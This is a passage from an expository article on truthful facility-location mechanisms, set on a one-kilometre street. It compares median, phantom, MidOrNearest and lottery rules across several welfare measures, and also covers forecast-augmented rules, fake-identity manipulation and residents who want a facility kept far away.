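Walsh gives the adapted median's ratios for all six measures and takes the total-distance ratio from Feldman and colleagues. Each ratio is the worst case over all profiles and all lists of sites.

| Measure | Median, any location | Adapted median, restricted sites | Best deterministic truthful rule, restricted sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total distance | 1 | 3 | 3 |
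| Maximum distance | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Utilitarian welfare | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Egalitarian welfare | unbounded | unbounded | unbounded |
| Social satisfaction | 1.5 | unbounded | unbounded |
| Minimum satisfaction | unbounded | unbounded | 2 (Walsh: unbounded) |

This short proof of the bound of 3 for total distance follows Feldman and colleagues. Suppose the rule builds at s although the best site is o, a distance g to the right. The median agent and everyone to its left are at least as close to s as to o, so each is at least g/2 from o. They make up at least half of the n agents, so the total distance to o is at least ng/4. Building at s instead of o adds nothing to their distances and at most g to each of the others, or at most ng/2 altogether. This increase is at most twice the total for o, so the total for s is at most three times the total for o.

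The rule comes arbitrarily close to this bound on any list with at least two sites. This happens when half the agents are just to the left of the halfway point between two neighbouring sites and the other half are at the right-hand site. A longer list doesn't improve the worst-case ratio, but it limits the average extra walk to at most half the gap between the two sites on either side of the median. With a possible site every 100 metres, that is at most 50 metres per household.

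If the only sites are 0 and 1, the approximation ratio is the same for utilitarian welfare as for total distance. An agent's utility from a facility at one end equals the agent's distance from the other end, so the welfare from building at 0 is the total distance to 1, and the welfare from building at 1 is the total distance to 0.

For maximum distance, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2020) prove in *Mechanism Design for Facility Location Games with Candidate Locations* that any rule that builds at the site nearest to some agent is within a factor of 3 of the optimum. Let D be the greatest distance from any agent to the best site. The chosen agent is at most D from the best site, so it is also at most D from its own nearest site, and the two sites are at most 2D apart. Every other agent is at most D from the best site and therefore at most 3D from the site the rule picks. The same proof works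 if any point between the outermost agents replaces the chosen agent, so it covers the adapted version of every efficient phantom rule.

Walsh gives an example in which the median comes close to an approximation ratio of 3. Suppose the sites are at 0 and 0.67, two households live at 0.33 and one lives at 1. The stop goes at 0, and the household at 1 walks the whole kilometre. With the stop at 0.67, nobody would walk more than 340 metres.

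### What a truthful rule cannot find out

Suppose there are only two sites, 1/4 and 3/4. An agent at 0.51 barely prefers the right-hand site, while an agent at 1.00 would be much worse off if the stop went on the left. A truthful rule has to treat them alike. If it built on the right for the agent at 1.00 but on the left for the agent at 0.51, with the other reports unchanged, the agent at 0.51 would claim to be at 1.00. All the lower bounds in the table use the fact that a truthful rule cannot respond when an agent moves further out on the side it already prefers.

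Walsh uses these two sites to show that no deterministic truthful rule has a ratio below 3 for maximum distance. Suppose two agents are at 0.49 and 0.51 and the rule builds at 0.25 (the case of 0.75 is symmetric). If the agent at 0.51 moves to 1.00, the stop must stay at 0.25, because otherwise an agent at 0.51 could report 1.00 and cut its walk from 0.26 to 0.24. The longest walk is then 0.75, but it would be 0.26 with the stop at the other site, so the ratio is 2.88. It approaches 3 as the two starting positions move closer to 1/2. The argument also works with more agents if the extra ones are at 1/2.

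Tang and colleagues prove the same limit with a similar pair of profiles.

The adapted versions of MidOrNearest and the median both have a ratio of 3, but they differ in how many metres they can add to the longest walk. On a one-kilometre street, the median can now make it up to 667 metres longer than necessary, while building at the site nearest to MidOrNearest's location adds at most 500 metres. Walsh's two profiles show that no deterministic truthful rule can guarantee less than 500, since the longest walk on such a street would be 750 metres when almost 250 was possible.

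For egalitarian welfare, Walsh uses sites at 0 and 1 and agents at 1/4 and 3/4. Suppose the rule builds at 0. If the agent at 3/4 moves to 1, the stop must again stay at 0, because otherwise an agent at 3/4 could report 1 and get the stop at the end it prefers. The agent at 1 then has a utility of 0, whereas the lowest utility with the stop at 1 would have been 1/4. No deterministic truthful rule therefore has a bounded ratio.

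The gap in this example is much smaller when measured in metres. The longest walk is 1,000 metres when it could have been 750. If people were willing to walk up to two kilometres, so that utility was 2 − d, the ratio would be only 1.25.

The approximation ratio for social satisfaction is unbounded for a similar reason, although the same near-tie increases total distance by only a factor of 3. With sites at 0 and 1, put one agent just to the left of 1/2 and another at 1. If the rule builds at 0, the agent near the middle travels almost its maximum possible distance, so its satisfaction is close to 0, and the other agent's is exactly 0. Building at 1 would give the agent there a satisfaction of 1.

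### A site near the middle helps

The impossibility results for egalitarian welfare and social satisfaction depend on lists that have sites only at the two ends. If a site is exactly in the middle, a council that always builds there gives everyone a utility and a satisfaction of at least 1/2, so the ratio is at most 2 for both welfare measures and both satisfaction measures. If the site is a distance t from the middle, the ratio is at most 2/(1 − 2t), which is 2.5 for a site at 0.40.

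Building at the site nearest to MidOrNearest's location does better for egalitarian welfare. When there is a site at 1/2, nobody walks more than 1/2 under this rule, and no other site could shorten the longest walk by more than two thirds. At worst, the lowest utility is therefore 1/2 when 5/6 was possible. The guarantee is 5/3, compared with 3/2 when the stop can go anywhere.

So a council that cares about the worst-off household should try hard to find a usable site near the middle of the street before it chooses a truthful rule.

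### Minimum satisfaction: a correction

Walsh also states that no deterministic truthful rule has a bounded ratio for minimum satisfaction. In his definition of satisfaction, he divides an agent's distance from the stop by max(x, 1 − x), the distance to the farther end of the street, but in his proof he divides it by the distance to the farthest allowed site. One version of his example has sites at 0.40, 0.41, 0.59 and 0.60 and an agent at 0.70. When the stop is at 0.40, this agent's satisfaction is 0 in the proof but 1 − 0.30/0.70, or about 0.57, by the stated formula.

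With the stated formula, the same rule, which builds at the site nearest to MidOrNearest's location, is truthful and has a ratio of 2. Suppose there are agents on both sides of the middle and the site nearest the middle is at 1/2 − t. Building there gives everyone a satisfaction of at least 1/2 − t, and agents to the left of the site at least 1/2. A site further left would be worse for agents to the right of 1/2 − t, so it could only help those who already have at least 1/2. A site on the other side of the middle must be at 1/2 + t or beyond, where an agent left of the middle has a satisfaction of at most 1 − 2t. Neither alternative can therefore more than double the minimum satisfaction. When all agents are on one side of the middle, a similar comparison gives the same bound.

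No deterministic truthful rule does better. In the proof with sites at 1/4 and 3/4, the agent who moves to 1 has a satisfaction of 1/4. If the facility were at the other site, that agent would have a satisfaction of 3/4, and the agent near the middle would have almost 1/2.

The adapted median's approximation ratio is unbounded, as Walsh says. With sites at 0, 1/2 and 1, two agents at 0 and one at 1, it builds at 0 and leaves the third agent with zero satisfaction. His general impossibility result also holds if satisfaction is measured against the farthest allowed site. A council that wants to use this measure therefore has to decide which distance to divide by, since that choice determines whether any guarantee is possible.

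### The five households with three sites

With sites at 0, 0.50 and 1, the adapted median puts the stop at 0 because the median, 0.20, is closer to 0 than to 0.50. The site at 0.50 would be better on every measure.

| Measure | Better if | Stop at 0 | Stop at 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total distance | lower | 1.85 | 1.45 |
| Maximum distance | lower | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Utilitarian welfare | higher | 3.15 | 3.55 |
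| Egalitarian welfare | higher | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Social satisfaction | higher | 2.46 | 3.23 |
| Minimum satisfaction | higher | 0 | 0.56 |

Three households prefer the site at 0, but they would walk just 300, 200 and 100 metres further if the stop were at 0.50. The two on the right would each save 500 metres. When the stop can go anywhere, moving it away from the median never shortens the total walking distance. Here it does, because the stop moves half a kilometre at once, past the three households on the left.

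The council can't fix this by building at whichever site has the smallest total distance to the reports. Suppose it did, and broke ties to the left. If everyone reported honestly, the stop would go at 0.50, but the household at 0.20 could report 0 instead. Both sites would then have a total of 1.65, so the stop would go at 0, and that household would walk 200 metres instead of 300.

The adapted MidOrNearest rule is truthful and picks 0.50. It is the better rule for this street, but not for every street. If four households lived at 0 and one at 1, it would still pick 0.50, giving a total distance of 2.50 when 1.00 was possible.

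### Lotteries over sites

A lottery can lower the ratio for total distance from 3 to 2. The median does badly when the median agent is almost halfway between two sites, while drawing a household at random does badly when it picks someone at the edge. Feldman and colleagues designed a lottery, called Spike, that balances the two risks by favouring votes near the middle of the sorted list. For k up to n/2, the chance that it picks one of the k leftmost votes is

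k / (2(n − k)),

and the chances on the right mirror those on the left. With five households, the five votes have probabilities of about 0.125, 0.208, 0.333, 0.208 and 0.125. Spike is universally truthful, since each place in the list gives a truthful rule by itself.

No truthful lottery has a ratio below 2, even if it is truthful only in expectation. Suppose the sites are at 0 and 1, and the lottery builds at 0 with probability p when one of two agents prefers each site. If the agents are at 0 and just past 1/2, building at 1 nearly triples the total distance, so the ratio is close to 3 − 2p. If they are at 1 and just short of 1/2, building at 0 nearly triples it, so the ratio is close to 1 + 2p. The larger of these two values is smallest at p = 1/2, where both are 2.

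On the households' street, Spike chooses the site at 0 two thirds of the time. Its expected total distance is 1.93, slightly worse than the median's 1.85. It can also choose the site at 1, where the total is 3.15.

Drawing one household at random and building at its favourite site is also truthful, but it is no longer group strategyproof when the sites are restricted. In an example from Feldman and colleagues, scaled to this street, two households live at 0.245 and 0.755, and the sites are 0, 0.50 and 1. If both households report honestly, the stop goes at 0 or 1 with equal probability, and each expects to walk 500 metres. If both name the middle site instead, each walks 255 metres.

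For maximum distance, lotteries have helped less. Tang and colleagues proved that no truthful lottery has a ratio below 2, and that no lottery over places in the sorted list, such as Spike, has a ratio below 3. Kanellopoulos and Voudouris have since extended the limit of 3 to every universally truthful lottery. Their paper is about placing two different facilities, but this proof uses only one.

Suppose there is a site every 100 metres, and two households live 51 metres to either side of the site at 0.50, at 0.449 and 0.551. That site is the best choice, but the households' nearest sites are 0.40 and 0.60, each 49 metres from the household that prefers it. If the stop goes at either of these, one household walks 151 metres. A deterministic truthful rule with a finite ratio builds at the median of the two favourite sites and one fixed phantom, so it chooses 0.50 only if its phantom is there.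 The council could face such a pair around any of the nine inner sites, and each rule that the lottery might draw chooses the best site for at most one of the nine pairs. The average ratio over the nine cases is therefore at least 2.74. This bound approaches 3 as sites are added and the households move closer to the midpoints between sites.

The best possible ratio for maximum distance is still unknown for lotteries that are truthful only in expectation, but it lies between 2 and 3.

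The guarantee for total distance also depends on the street being a line. Kanellopoulos and Voudouris show that when distances can be any kind, such as travel times through a network, no deterministic truthful rule can guarantee a ratio below 2n − 1, which is 9 for five households. Feldman and colleagues proved that drawing a household at random still keeps the expected total within three times the minimum. For maximum distance, Tang and colleagues' bound of 3 still holds if the council always builds at the site nearest to one particular household, though the other households might object.

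## Using knowledge of where people are likely to be

The approximation ratios so far come from the worst profile anybody could construct, such as 99 households at one end of a street and one in the middle. A council with a census or a passenger survey may know that nothing like that will happen. It can then estimate how a rule will do on a likely profile, and choose a rule to suit the street. (Calculations without a named source are again original.)

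### What the median is likely to lose

Suppose many households have positions drawn independently from one distribution, and every stretch of the street, however short, has some chance of containing a household. Let m be the distribution's median, the point with half the probability on each side.

As the number of households grows, the outermost ones get arbitrarily close to 0 and 1, and the median report gets arbitrarily close to m. The longest walk therefore tends to max(m, 1 − m), when 1/2 was possible, and the median's ratio for maximum distance tends to

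2 · max(m, 1 − m).

The lowest utility tends to min(m, 1 − m), when 1/2 was again possible, so the ratio for egalitarian welfare tends to

1 / (2 · min(m, 1 − m)).

| Median of the distribution | Ratio for maximum distance | Ratio for egalitarian welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.40 | 1.2 | 1.25 |
| 0.30 | 1.4 | 1.67 |
| 0.20 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| 0.10 | 1.8 | 5 |

Both ratios are 1 for any symmetric distribution, because m is then 1/2. The worst-case ratios, 2 and unbounded, are a fair description only if about half the households are clustered at one end.

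The median does somewhat worse for smaller groups. If every position on the street is equally likely, its approximation ratio for maximum distance averages 1.38 for five households, 1.08 for 101 and 1.03 for 1,001.

Convergence can be much slower when people live in clusters. Suppose 45% of households live very near each end of the street and 10% live in between. The distribution is symmetric, so the limit is 1. But with 101 households, there is about a 31% chance that more than half of them live near the same end. The stop then goes at that end, and the longest walk is almost twice as long as necessary.

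MidOrNearest's ratio tends to 1 on both measures for every distribution that covers the whole street, however lopsided, but it can do badly if one half of the street is empty.

### Three rules on a lopsided street

Caragiannis and colleagues show where any phantom rule places the facility in a large population. It goes at the point where the share of agents to its left and the share of phantoms to its left add up to 1. (The full list has almost equal numbers of agents and phantoms, so half of the list is then on the left.)

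Suppose half the households are spread evenly over the first 200 metres of the street and the other half over the remaining 800. With evenly spaced phantoms, the share of phantoms to the left of x is x itself. The share of households to the left of x is 0.375 + 0.625x for any x above 0.20. The two shares add up to 1 at x = 0.385.

| Rule | Stop | Average walk | Longest walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.20 | 250 m | 800 m |
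| Evenly spaced phantoms | 0.385 | 271 m | 615 m |
| MidOrNearest | 0.50 | 306 m | 500 m |

MidOrNearest's worst-case ratio for total distance is 99 for 100 households, but on this street the mechanism adds only about 22% to the total. A council that expects a street like this one can use it to shorten the longest walk by 300 metres, though the average walk becomes 56 metres longer.

Caragiannis and colleagues use the same limit to study how well truthful rules estimate a population's mean. As with squared distance, evenly spaced phantoms miss the mean by at most 1/4, while the median can miss it by as much as 1/2. They prove that in a large population no anonymous, efficient and truthful rule has a worst-case error below 1/4. On the lopsided street the mean is 0.35, so the median misses it by 0.15 and evenly spaced phantoms miss it by 0.035.

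The comparison depends on the distribution. With normal distributions cut off at 0 and 1, evenly spaced phantoms had the smaller error for most combinations of mean and spread. The median did better when opinions were close together, because it is then already a good estimate of the mean, while the phantoms pull the result towards the middle of the scale.

They also have a result that requires almost no knowledge. If the number of reports is even and the distribution is symmetric, breaking the tie with a phantom anywhere on the line is at least as accurate as always taking the left or the right middle report. Suppose the phantom is left of the distribution's centre. The rule differs from taking the left middle report only when that report is left of the phantom, and it then moves the result right, towards the centre. If the phantom is right of the centre, the same argument works with the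 right middle report, which has the same average error as the left one.

### Tuning the percentile

Instead of moving the phantoms, a council can build at a fixed percentile of the sorted reports. On the lopsided street about 69% of households live to the left of 0.50, so the 69th-percentile report is close to the middle, and the stop is nearly the same as under MidOrNearest. But if all the households were squeezed into the left half of the street in the same pattern, the 69th-percentile report would be near 0.25, still midway between the outermost households, while MidOrNearest would place the stop near 0.50. The percentile rule is therefore better for a council that knows the shape of the distribution but not its exact position.

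In *Analysis and Optimization of Multi-dimensional Percentile Mechanisms*, Sui, Boutilier and Sandholm chose percentiles by simulation. They generated 500 profiles of 101 agents from a known distribution, tried all possible percentiles and kept those with the lowest average cost. Each percentile rule is truthful, so a mistake about the distribution can make the location worse but can't give anybody a reason to lie.

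For one facility, tuning cannot improve on the median, which minimizes total distance on every profile. Sui and colleagues therefore tested two or more facilities, with each agent using the nearest. For two facilities, they compared the tuned rule with placing them at the two outermost reports, the only percentile rule with a bounded worst-case ratio for total distance.

| Distribution | Tuned percentiles | Total distance, tuned | Total distance, outermost reports |
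|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 10 | 25% and 75% | 123.7 | 242.4 |
| Normal | 25% and 75% | 76.5 | 340.9 |
| Mixture of three normals | 17% and 68% | 165.1 | 523.2 |

Under the rule with the best worst-case guarantee, people travel between two and four and a half times as far. If people's locations are uniformly distributed along a one-kilometre street, the average walk is about 240 metres instead of 122.

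The tuned rule has no such guarantee, though. If 80 of the 101 households live at one end of the street and 21 at the other, the reports at 25% and 75% both come from the larger group. The rule therefore puts both stops at that group's end, and the other 21 households walk the whole street, even though nobody would have to walk if there were one stop at each end.

In *The k-Facility Location Problem Via Optimal Transport*, Auricchio and Zhang (2024) study the Bayesian approximation ratio, which is a rule's expected cost divided by the expected optimal cost. They prove that for every distribution meeting some smoothness conditions, some choice of percentiles makes this ratio tend to 1 as the number of independent agents grows. The best percentiles stay the same if the distribution shifts or stretches, so a council can choose them without knowing the distribution's mean or variance.

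If the council tunes the rule to a slightly wrong distribution, the limit exceeds 1 by an amount proportional to the error. Auricchio and Zhang measure the error as the farthest distance any part of one distribution would have to move to turn it into the other. Under this measure, even a small unexpected settlement at the far end of the street counts as a large error.

*Designing Optimal Mechanisms to Locate Facilities with Insufficient Capacity for Bayesian Agents* (2024) applies the method to facilities that can't serve everyone. The Bayesian ratio was at most 1.02 in every case tested. For one facility and a symmetric Beta distribution (one of a family of distributions on values between 0 and 1), the best percentile was again the median.

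### Building at a forecast

A council may have only a single prediction of the best location, perhaps from a machine-learning model trained on past journeys. Agrawal, Balkanski and colleagues (2022), in *Learning-Augmented Mechanism Design*, propose a rule called MinMaxP that uses such a prediction. The rule places the facility at the predicted location if that lies between the outermost reports, and otherwise at whichever outermost report is closer to it.

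This is the median of the n reports and n − 1 phantoms at the forecast. If reports lie on both sides of the forecast, each side has at most n − 1 of them, so the median is the forecast. If all the reports are to its right, the phantoms fill the first n − 1 places and the median is the leftmost report. The rule is therefore truthful, provided the council fixes the forecast before it sees any reports. MidOrNearest is the same rule with a forecast of 1/2.

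When the goal is to minimize the maximum distance, a correct forecast is the midpoint between the outermost agents. MinMaxP places the facility there, which is optimal. If the forecast is wrong, the facility is still between the outermost agents, so the ratio is at most 2. MinMaxP therefore has a *consistency* (its guarantee with a correct forecast) of 1 and a *robustness* (its guarantee with any forecast) of 2. No deterministic truthful rule can improve on either.

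Between these extremes, the extra distance is never more than the forecast's error. The longest walk exceeds the optimum by the distance from the stop to the midpoint, and moving the forecast to the nearest outermost report can only bring it closer to the midpoint. The results for the five households, whose midpoint is 0.45, are as follows.

| Forecast | Stop | Longest walk | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
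| 0.45 | 0.45 | 350 m | 1 |
| 0.35 | 0.35 | 450 m | 1.29 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 600 m | 1.71 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 700 m | 2 |

Let η be the forecast's error divided by the optimal maximum distance. The approximation ratio is at most 1 + min(1, η). Chan, Lin and Wang (2025) prove in *Strategyproof Facility Location with Prediction* that no deterministic truthful rule has a better guarantee for any η.

They also prove that a council loses the worst-case benefit of a correct forecast if it puts only some of the phantoms there. Suppose one phantom is further left, n − 1 households are at a single point between that phantom and the forecast, and the last household is as far to the right of the forecast as the others are to the left. The forecast is then correct. But the n − 1 households and the phantom to their left make up n of the 2n − 1 entries, so the stop goes where the n − 1 households are, and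 the last household walks twice as far as necessary. MinMaxP is therefore the only deterministic, anonymous and truthful rule with a bounded ratio that benefits, in the worst case, from a correct forecast.

MinMaxP has only a weak guarantee for other measures. Like MidOrNearest, it can make the total distance n − 1 times as large as necessary. Chan and colleagues show that it is also the only such rule that is always optimal for a p-norm, with p between 1 and infinity, when the forecast of that norm's best location is correct. If the forecast is wrong, MinMaxP can do much worse than the median. With 99 households at 0, one at 1 and a forecast of 1, its 2-norm is 10 times the minimum, whereas the median's is never more than 1.41 times the minimum. A council that wants to minimise squared distances therefore needs great confidence in its forecast to choose MinMaxP over the median.

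### A bad forecast and the worst-off household

The limit of 2 does not extend to the worst-off agent's utility. Walsh gives an example with agents at 0 and 1 and a forecast of 0. MinMaxP places the facility at 0, which leaves the agent at 1 with zero utility, so its ratio for egalitarian welfare is unbounded, like the median's.

Walsh's remedy is to trim extreme forecasts. The council picks a number γ between 0 and 1/2, raises any forecast below γ to γ and lowers any forecast above 1 − γ to 1 − γ. The ratio for egalitarian welfare is then at most (2 − γ)/(2 − 2γ) if the original forecast was correct, and at most (1 + γ)/(2γ) however inaccurate it was.

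| γ | Forecast correct | Any forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (MinMaxP) | 1 | unbounded |
| 0.10 | 1.06 | 5.5 |
| 0.20 | 1.13 | 3 |
| 0.30 | 1.21 | 2.17 |
| 0.50 (MidOrNearest) | 1.5 | 1.5 |

A forecast of 0.05 can be correct only if everybody lives within the first 100 metres of the street, which is a strong assumption. Trimming does little harm even if the forecast is correct, since with γ = 0.20 it never adds more than 100 metres to the longest walk. Walsh notes that the ratio for maximum distance with a correct forecast jumps from 1 to 2 for any γ above zero, but this happens only where everybody lives close together, so the ratio overstates the harm from trimming.

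### Lotteries with forecasts

LRM guarantees an expected ratio of 3/2 for maximum distance without any forecast. *Randomized Strategic Facility Location with Predictions* (Balkanski, Gkatzelis and Shahkarami, 2024) shows that no truthful lottery can combine this guarantee with MinMaxP's perfect result for a correct forecast. If a truthful lottery has a ratio of 1 + δ when the forecast is correct, with δ between 0 and 1/2, its worst-case ratio over all forecasts is at least 2 − δ. This holds even if the forecast gives every agent's position.

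The proof uses two lies, and a short version of it can be given using the street example. Suppose some lottery has a ratio below 2 − δ for every forecast. Two households live at 1/3 and 2/3, and the forecast puts them at 1/3 and 1.

The household at 1/3 can report 0, which makes its home the midpoint of the reports. The optimum for those reports is 1/3, and the lottery's expected distance from the midpoint must be less than (1 − δ)/3, so lying gives the household an expected walk shorter than that. The household at 2/3 can report 1, which makes the forecast look correct and its home the midpoint. The lottery's expected distance from that point must then be at most δ/3.

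If the lottery is truthful, honest reports must give both households expected walks at least as short as these, so the two would add up to less than 1/3. But the households are 1/3 apart, so their walks add up to at least 1/3 wherever the stop goes.

The council reaches the limit by running LRM with probability 2δ and MinMaxP otherwise. At δ = 1/4, each mechanism runs with probability 1/2, and the ratio is 1.25 if the forecast is correct and at most 1.75 if it isn't.

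Chan and colleagues show that if a forecast's error may be half the optimal maximum distance or more, no truthful lottery can guarantee a ratio below 3/2, which LRM achieves without a forecast. For the five households, half the optimum is 175 metres, so a council that can't trust its forecast to within that distance gets a better guarantee from LRM. If the council cares about the largest expected walk instead, it doesn't need a forecast, because the coin flip between the two outermost reports is optimal.

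### Advice that is mostly right

A forecast may also give a predicted position for each household, with most predictions accurate and a few badly wrong. In *MAC Advice for Facility Location Mechanism Design*, Barak, Gupta and Talgam-Cohen (2024) allow a share δ of the predictions, below one half, to be wrong by any amount. If the facility is built at the point that minimises total distance to the predicted positions, the true total distance is at most 1 + 4δ/(1 − 2δ) times the minimum. This bound is 1.22 times the minimum when 5% of the predictions are wrong.

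On a line, the council can do better by asking people for their locations and using the median, which gives an approximation ratio of 1. Such predictions are more useful in a town where the stop can go anywhere. *Facility Location Mechanism Design* (Barak, 2026) gives a truthful lottery with a ratio of 4/π, or about 1.27. The lottery rotates the map by a random angle and takes the median of the reports along each axis. The predictions beat that guarantee only if no more than about 6% of them are wrong.

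Predictions can also help with two stops on a line. Barak and colleagues design a truthful lottery with an expected ratio of 3.6 plus a term that goes to zero as δ does, compared with 4 for the best earlier lottery. The council can't simply build where the predictions suggest. If half the households live at 0 and half at 1, one prediction that puts a household extremely far away is enough to move one of the two stops there.

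With a single stop, even one wrong prediction can lengthen the longest walk. Suppose the council predicts four of the five households correctly but puts the one at 0.80 at 0.40. The predicted midpoint is 0.25, so MinMaxP places the stop there and the longest walk is 550 metres instead of 350. Balkanski and colleagues prove that other mechanisms have this weakness too. Even if the council knows exactly where all but one of the households are, it may be unable to guarantee a ratio below 2 without a lottery, or below 3/2 with one. If the known households are all at 0, the best location depends entirely on where the last household is, and that household can exaggerate its position as freely as before.

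## When the promise of truthful reporting fails

Under the median, no household can bring the stop closer by lying about where it lives, but the proof takes several things for granted. Each household files one report, cares about one position and wants the stop nearby, and the council places a single stop on a line. Where one of these conditions fails, people may gain by misreporting. Even where they all hold, people may not realise that the truth is their best answer. (Calculations without a named source are again original.)

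### Fake identities

Suppose the council collects reports through a web form that asks only for an email address. The household at 0.60 files its own report and two more at 0.60 under invented names. The sorted list is now 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.80, so the stop moves from 0.20 to 0.60.

All three reports give the household's true position, so a council checking for implausible positions would find nothing wrong. The only sign of a problem would be that five households had sent seven reports. If the council has no list of households, it can still work out how many extra reports would change the result. On this street, two are enough. If 300 households wanted the stop at one end and 200 at the other, the smaller group would need at least 100 extra reports.

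Todo, Iwasaki and Yokoo (2011), in *False-name-proof Mechanism Design without Money*, worked out which rules are safe when an agent can file any number of reports, true or false. Among anonymous and efficient deterministic rules, the safe ones place all the phantoms at a single point, which must stay the same however many reports come in. The leftmost rule and MidOrNearest both meet this condition, but the rule with evenly spaced phantoms does not, and the same two fake reports would move its stop from 0.40 to 0.57.

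When all the phantoms are at one point, the facility goes as close to that point as it can without leaving the range of the reports. Repeating a report therefore changes nothing, and a fake report outside the range can move the facility only towards the phantoms, away from everyone who reported honestly. Todo and colleagues show that an anonymous and efficient rule resists fake identities exactly when a newcomer never brings the facility closer to anyone who was there before, a property economists had already studied. A fake report has the same effect as a newcomer, so nobody gains by adding one under such a rule.

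These rules can do badly on total distance. Suppose a rule places the facility at 1/2 or further right when one agent reports 0 and another reports 1. (If it places the facility further left, swap left and right.) With n − 1 agents at 0 and one at 1, the facility can't be any closer to 0, because then the agent at 0 in the two-agent case could bring it closer by submitting n − 1 reports. The total distance is therefore at least n/2, while placing the facility at 0 would give a total of 1. Todo and colleagues use this argument to prove that the ratio must grow in proportion to n. For the efficient deterministic rules, the ratio is n − 1.

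Lotteries improve the approximation ratio for total distance only a little. LRM also resists fake identities, and its ratio is n/2. Todo and colleagues prove a lower bound of (n − 1)/2 for such lotteries. Counting the lone agent's distance raises this bound to n/2, so LRM has the best possible ratio.

Protecting against fake reports doesn't worsen the best ratios for maximum distance, which are still 2 without a lottery and 3/2 with one. A council that has chosen MidOrNearest to help the worst-off household doesn't need to worry about fake reports, but a council that wants the median has to check who is reporting.

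### Agents with several positions

Some agents care about more than one position, such as an estate agent with several properties to let. Procaccia and Tennenholtz give an example with two owners. One has a property at 0 and two at 1, and the other has two at 0. Each wants to minimise the total distance from the stop to their own properties. If the council puts the stop at the median of all five reported positions, truthful reports place it at 0, and the first owner's total is 2. If that owner reports all three properties at 1, the stop moves to 1 and the total distance to their real properties falls to 1.

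The council can prevent this by replacing each property's position with the median of its owner's properties before taking the overall median. In the example, the first owner's median is 1, counted three times, and the second owner's is 0, counted twice. The stop therefore goes at 1, and the first owner gets their favourite location without lying.

This makes the rule truthful, but the total distance can be up to three times the minimum. Suppose one owner has 51 properties at 0 and 50 at 1, and another has 101 at 1. The owners' medians are 0 and 1, each counted 101 times, and the left tie-break puts the stop at 0. The total distance is 151, compared with 51 if the stop were at 1. Procaccia and Tennenholtz credit Dekel and colleagues with the bound of 3 and with proving that no deterministic truthful rule has a better one.

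A lottery can choose an owner with probability proportional to the number of properties they own and build at that owner's median. For two owners with equally many properties, its approximation ratio is 2. With n such owners, the ratio can get arbitrarily close to 3 − 2/n. Owners can also collude to reduce their expected distances. Suppose one has properties at −3, −2 and 1 and the other at −1, 2 and 3. If both report truthfully, each has an expected total distance of 7. If both report all their properties at 0, each has a total distance of 6.

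Both rules assume that the council knows how many properties each person owns. Yan and Chen (2020), in *Strategyproof Facility Location Mechanisms with Richer Action Spaces*, also allow owners to list a property twice or leave one out. They find that an anonymous and efficient rule that is safe against all these manipulations must be a phantom median that counts each owner's median only once. The total distance can then be much larger than necessary. If one owner has 99 properties at 1 and two people own one property each at 0, the stop goes at 0 and the total distance is 99, whereas a stop at 1 would reduce it to 2. So the council would do better to take the number of properties from a land register, if there is one.

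The mechanism also needs information about which reports belong to the same owner. Yan and Chen prove that without it, the only truthful rules are those whose outcome doesn't depend on the reports.

Wang and colleagues count each owner once and measure satisfaction, which now runs from 0 at the owner's worst location to 1 at the best. The median of the owners' medians has a ratio of 2 for social satisfaction, compared with 3/2 when each person has one position. In their worst case, one owner has properties at 0 and 1/2 and the other at 1/2 and 1. Taking the left median each time puts the stop at 0, which is the best location for the first owner and the worst for the second. A stop at 1/2 would fully satisfy both.

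The council could not avoid this by choosing more carefully between an owner's two middle properties. Suppose the first owner has 51 properties at 0 and 50 at 1/2, and the second has 51 at 1/2 and 50 at 1. Each owner then has a single median, but the ratio is still 1.99.

The same examples show that the ratio for minimum satisfaction is unbounded, but always building at 1/2 still keeps this ratio to at most 2. If owners care only about their farthest property, the midpoint between each owner's outermost properties replaces the median, and the median restricted to the range from 1/5 to 4/5 still has a ratio of 5/4 for social satisfaction.

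### People who want the facility far away

People usually want a school or hospital nearby and a prison far away, as *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (2023) points out. For someone who wants the facility far away, home is the worst location, and other locations are better the further they are from home. These preferences are called single-dipped, and the median mechanism doesn't guarantee truthful reporting when people have them.

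Suppose the council uses the median to site a waste plant on the street. Honest reports put it at 0.20, right next to a household. If that household reports 0.60 instead, the plant moves to 0.60.

Asking people for their favourite location instead of their address doesn't solve the problem. The household at 0.20 would name 1.00, the far end. But if the other reports let it move the plant only between 0 and 0.25, naming 1.00 would put the plant at 0.25, which is 0.05 from the household. Naming 0 would put the plant at 0, which is 0.20 away, four times as far.

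If everybody wants the facility far away, the council can use the *majority rule*. It builds at 1 if at least half the agents live at or to the left of 1/2, and otherwise at 0. Everyone's favourite location is the end farther from home, so the rule is a vote between the two ends. A false report can only add a vote for the end the agent likes less.

Three of the five households live in the left half, so the majority rule puts the plant at 1. An agent's satisfaction with an unwanted facility is its distance from the facility divided by the greatest distance possible for that agent. Total satisfaction is 3.92 with the plant at 1 and 2.54 with it at 0, so the majority rule is optimal here. However, the household at 0.80 has a satisfaction of only 0.25.

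At least half of the n agents always get their favourite end, so total satisfaction is between n/2 and n, and the ratio is at most 2. The rule reaches this ratio when the agents are at 1/2 and 1. It builds at 1, which gives the agent at 1/2 a satisfaction of 1 and the agent at 1 a satisfaction of 0, while a facility at 0 would have given both a satisfaction of 1. Mei and colleagues prove that no deterministic truthful rule does better.

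A lottery lowers the ratio to 4/3 by choosing each end with probability equal to the share of agents who prefer it. Let q be the share who prefer the better end. With probability q, the lottery picks that end and achieves the optimum. Otherwise it picks the other end, where the 1 − q who prefer it are fully satisfied. The expected total is therefore at least q + (1 − q)² of the optimum, which is never below 3/4. Wang and colleagues show that no truthful lottery has a ratio below about 1.045, so a truthful lottery with a ratio below 4/3 may exist.

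Neither rule protects the worst-off agent. With agents at 0 and 1, both rules always build at 0 or 1, although building at 1/2 would give each agent a satisfaction of 1/2. Wang and colleagues conjecture that every deterministic truthful rule has an unbounded approximation ratio for minimum satisfaction.

If only a few people dislike the bus stop, everyone else still can't gain by misreporting their location under the median mechanism, because the proof for each agent holds whatever the others report. A list of addresses won't show who dislikes the stop, so the council has to find out another way, such as at a public meeting.

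### Two stops, or a whole town

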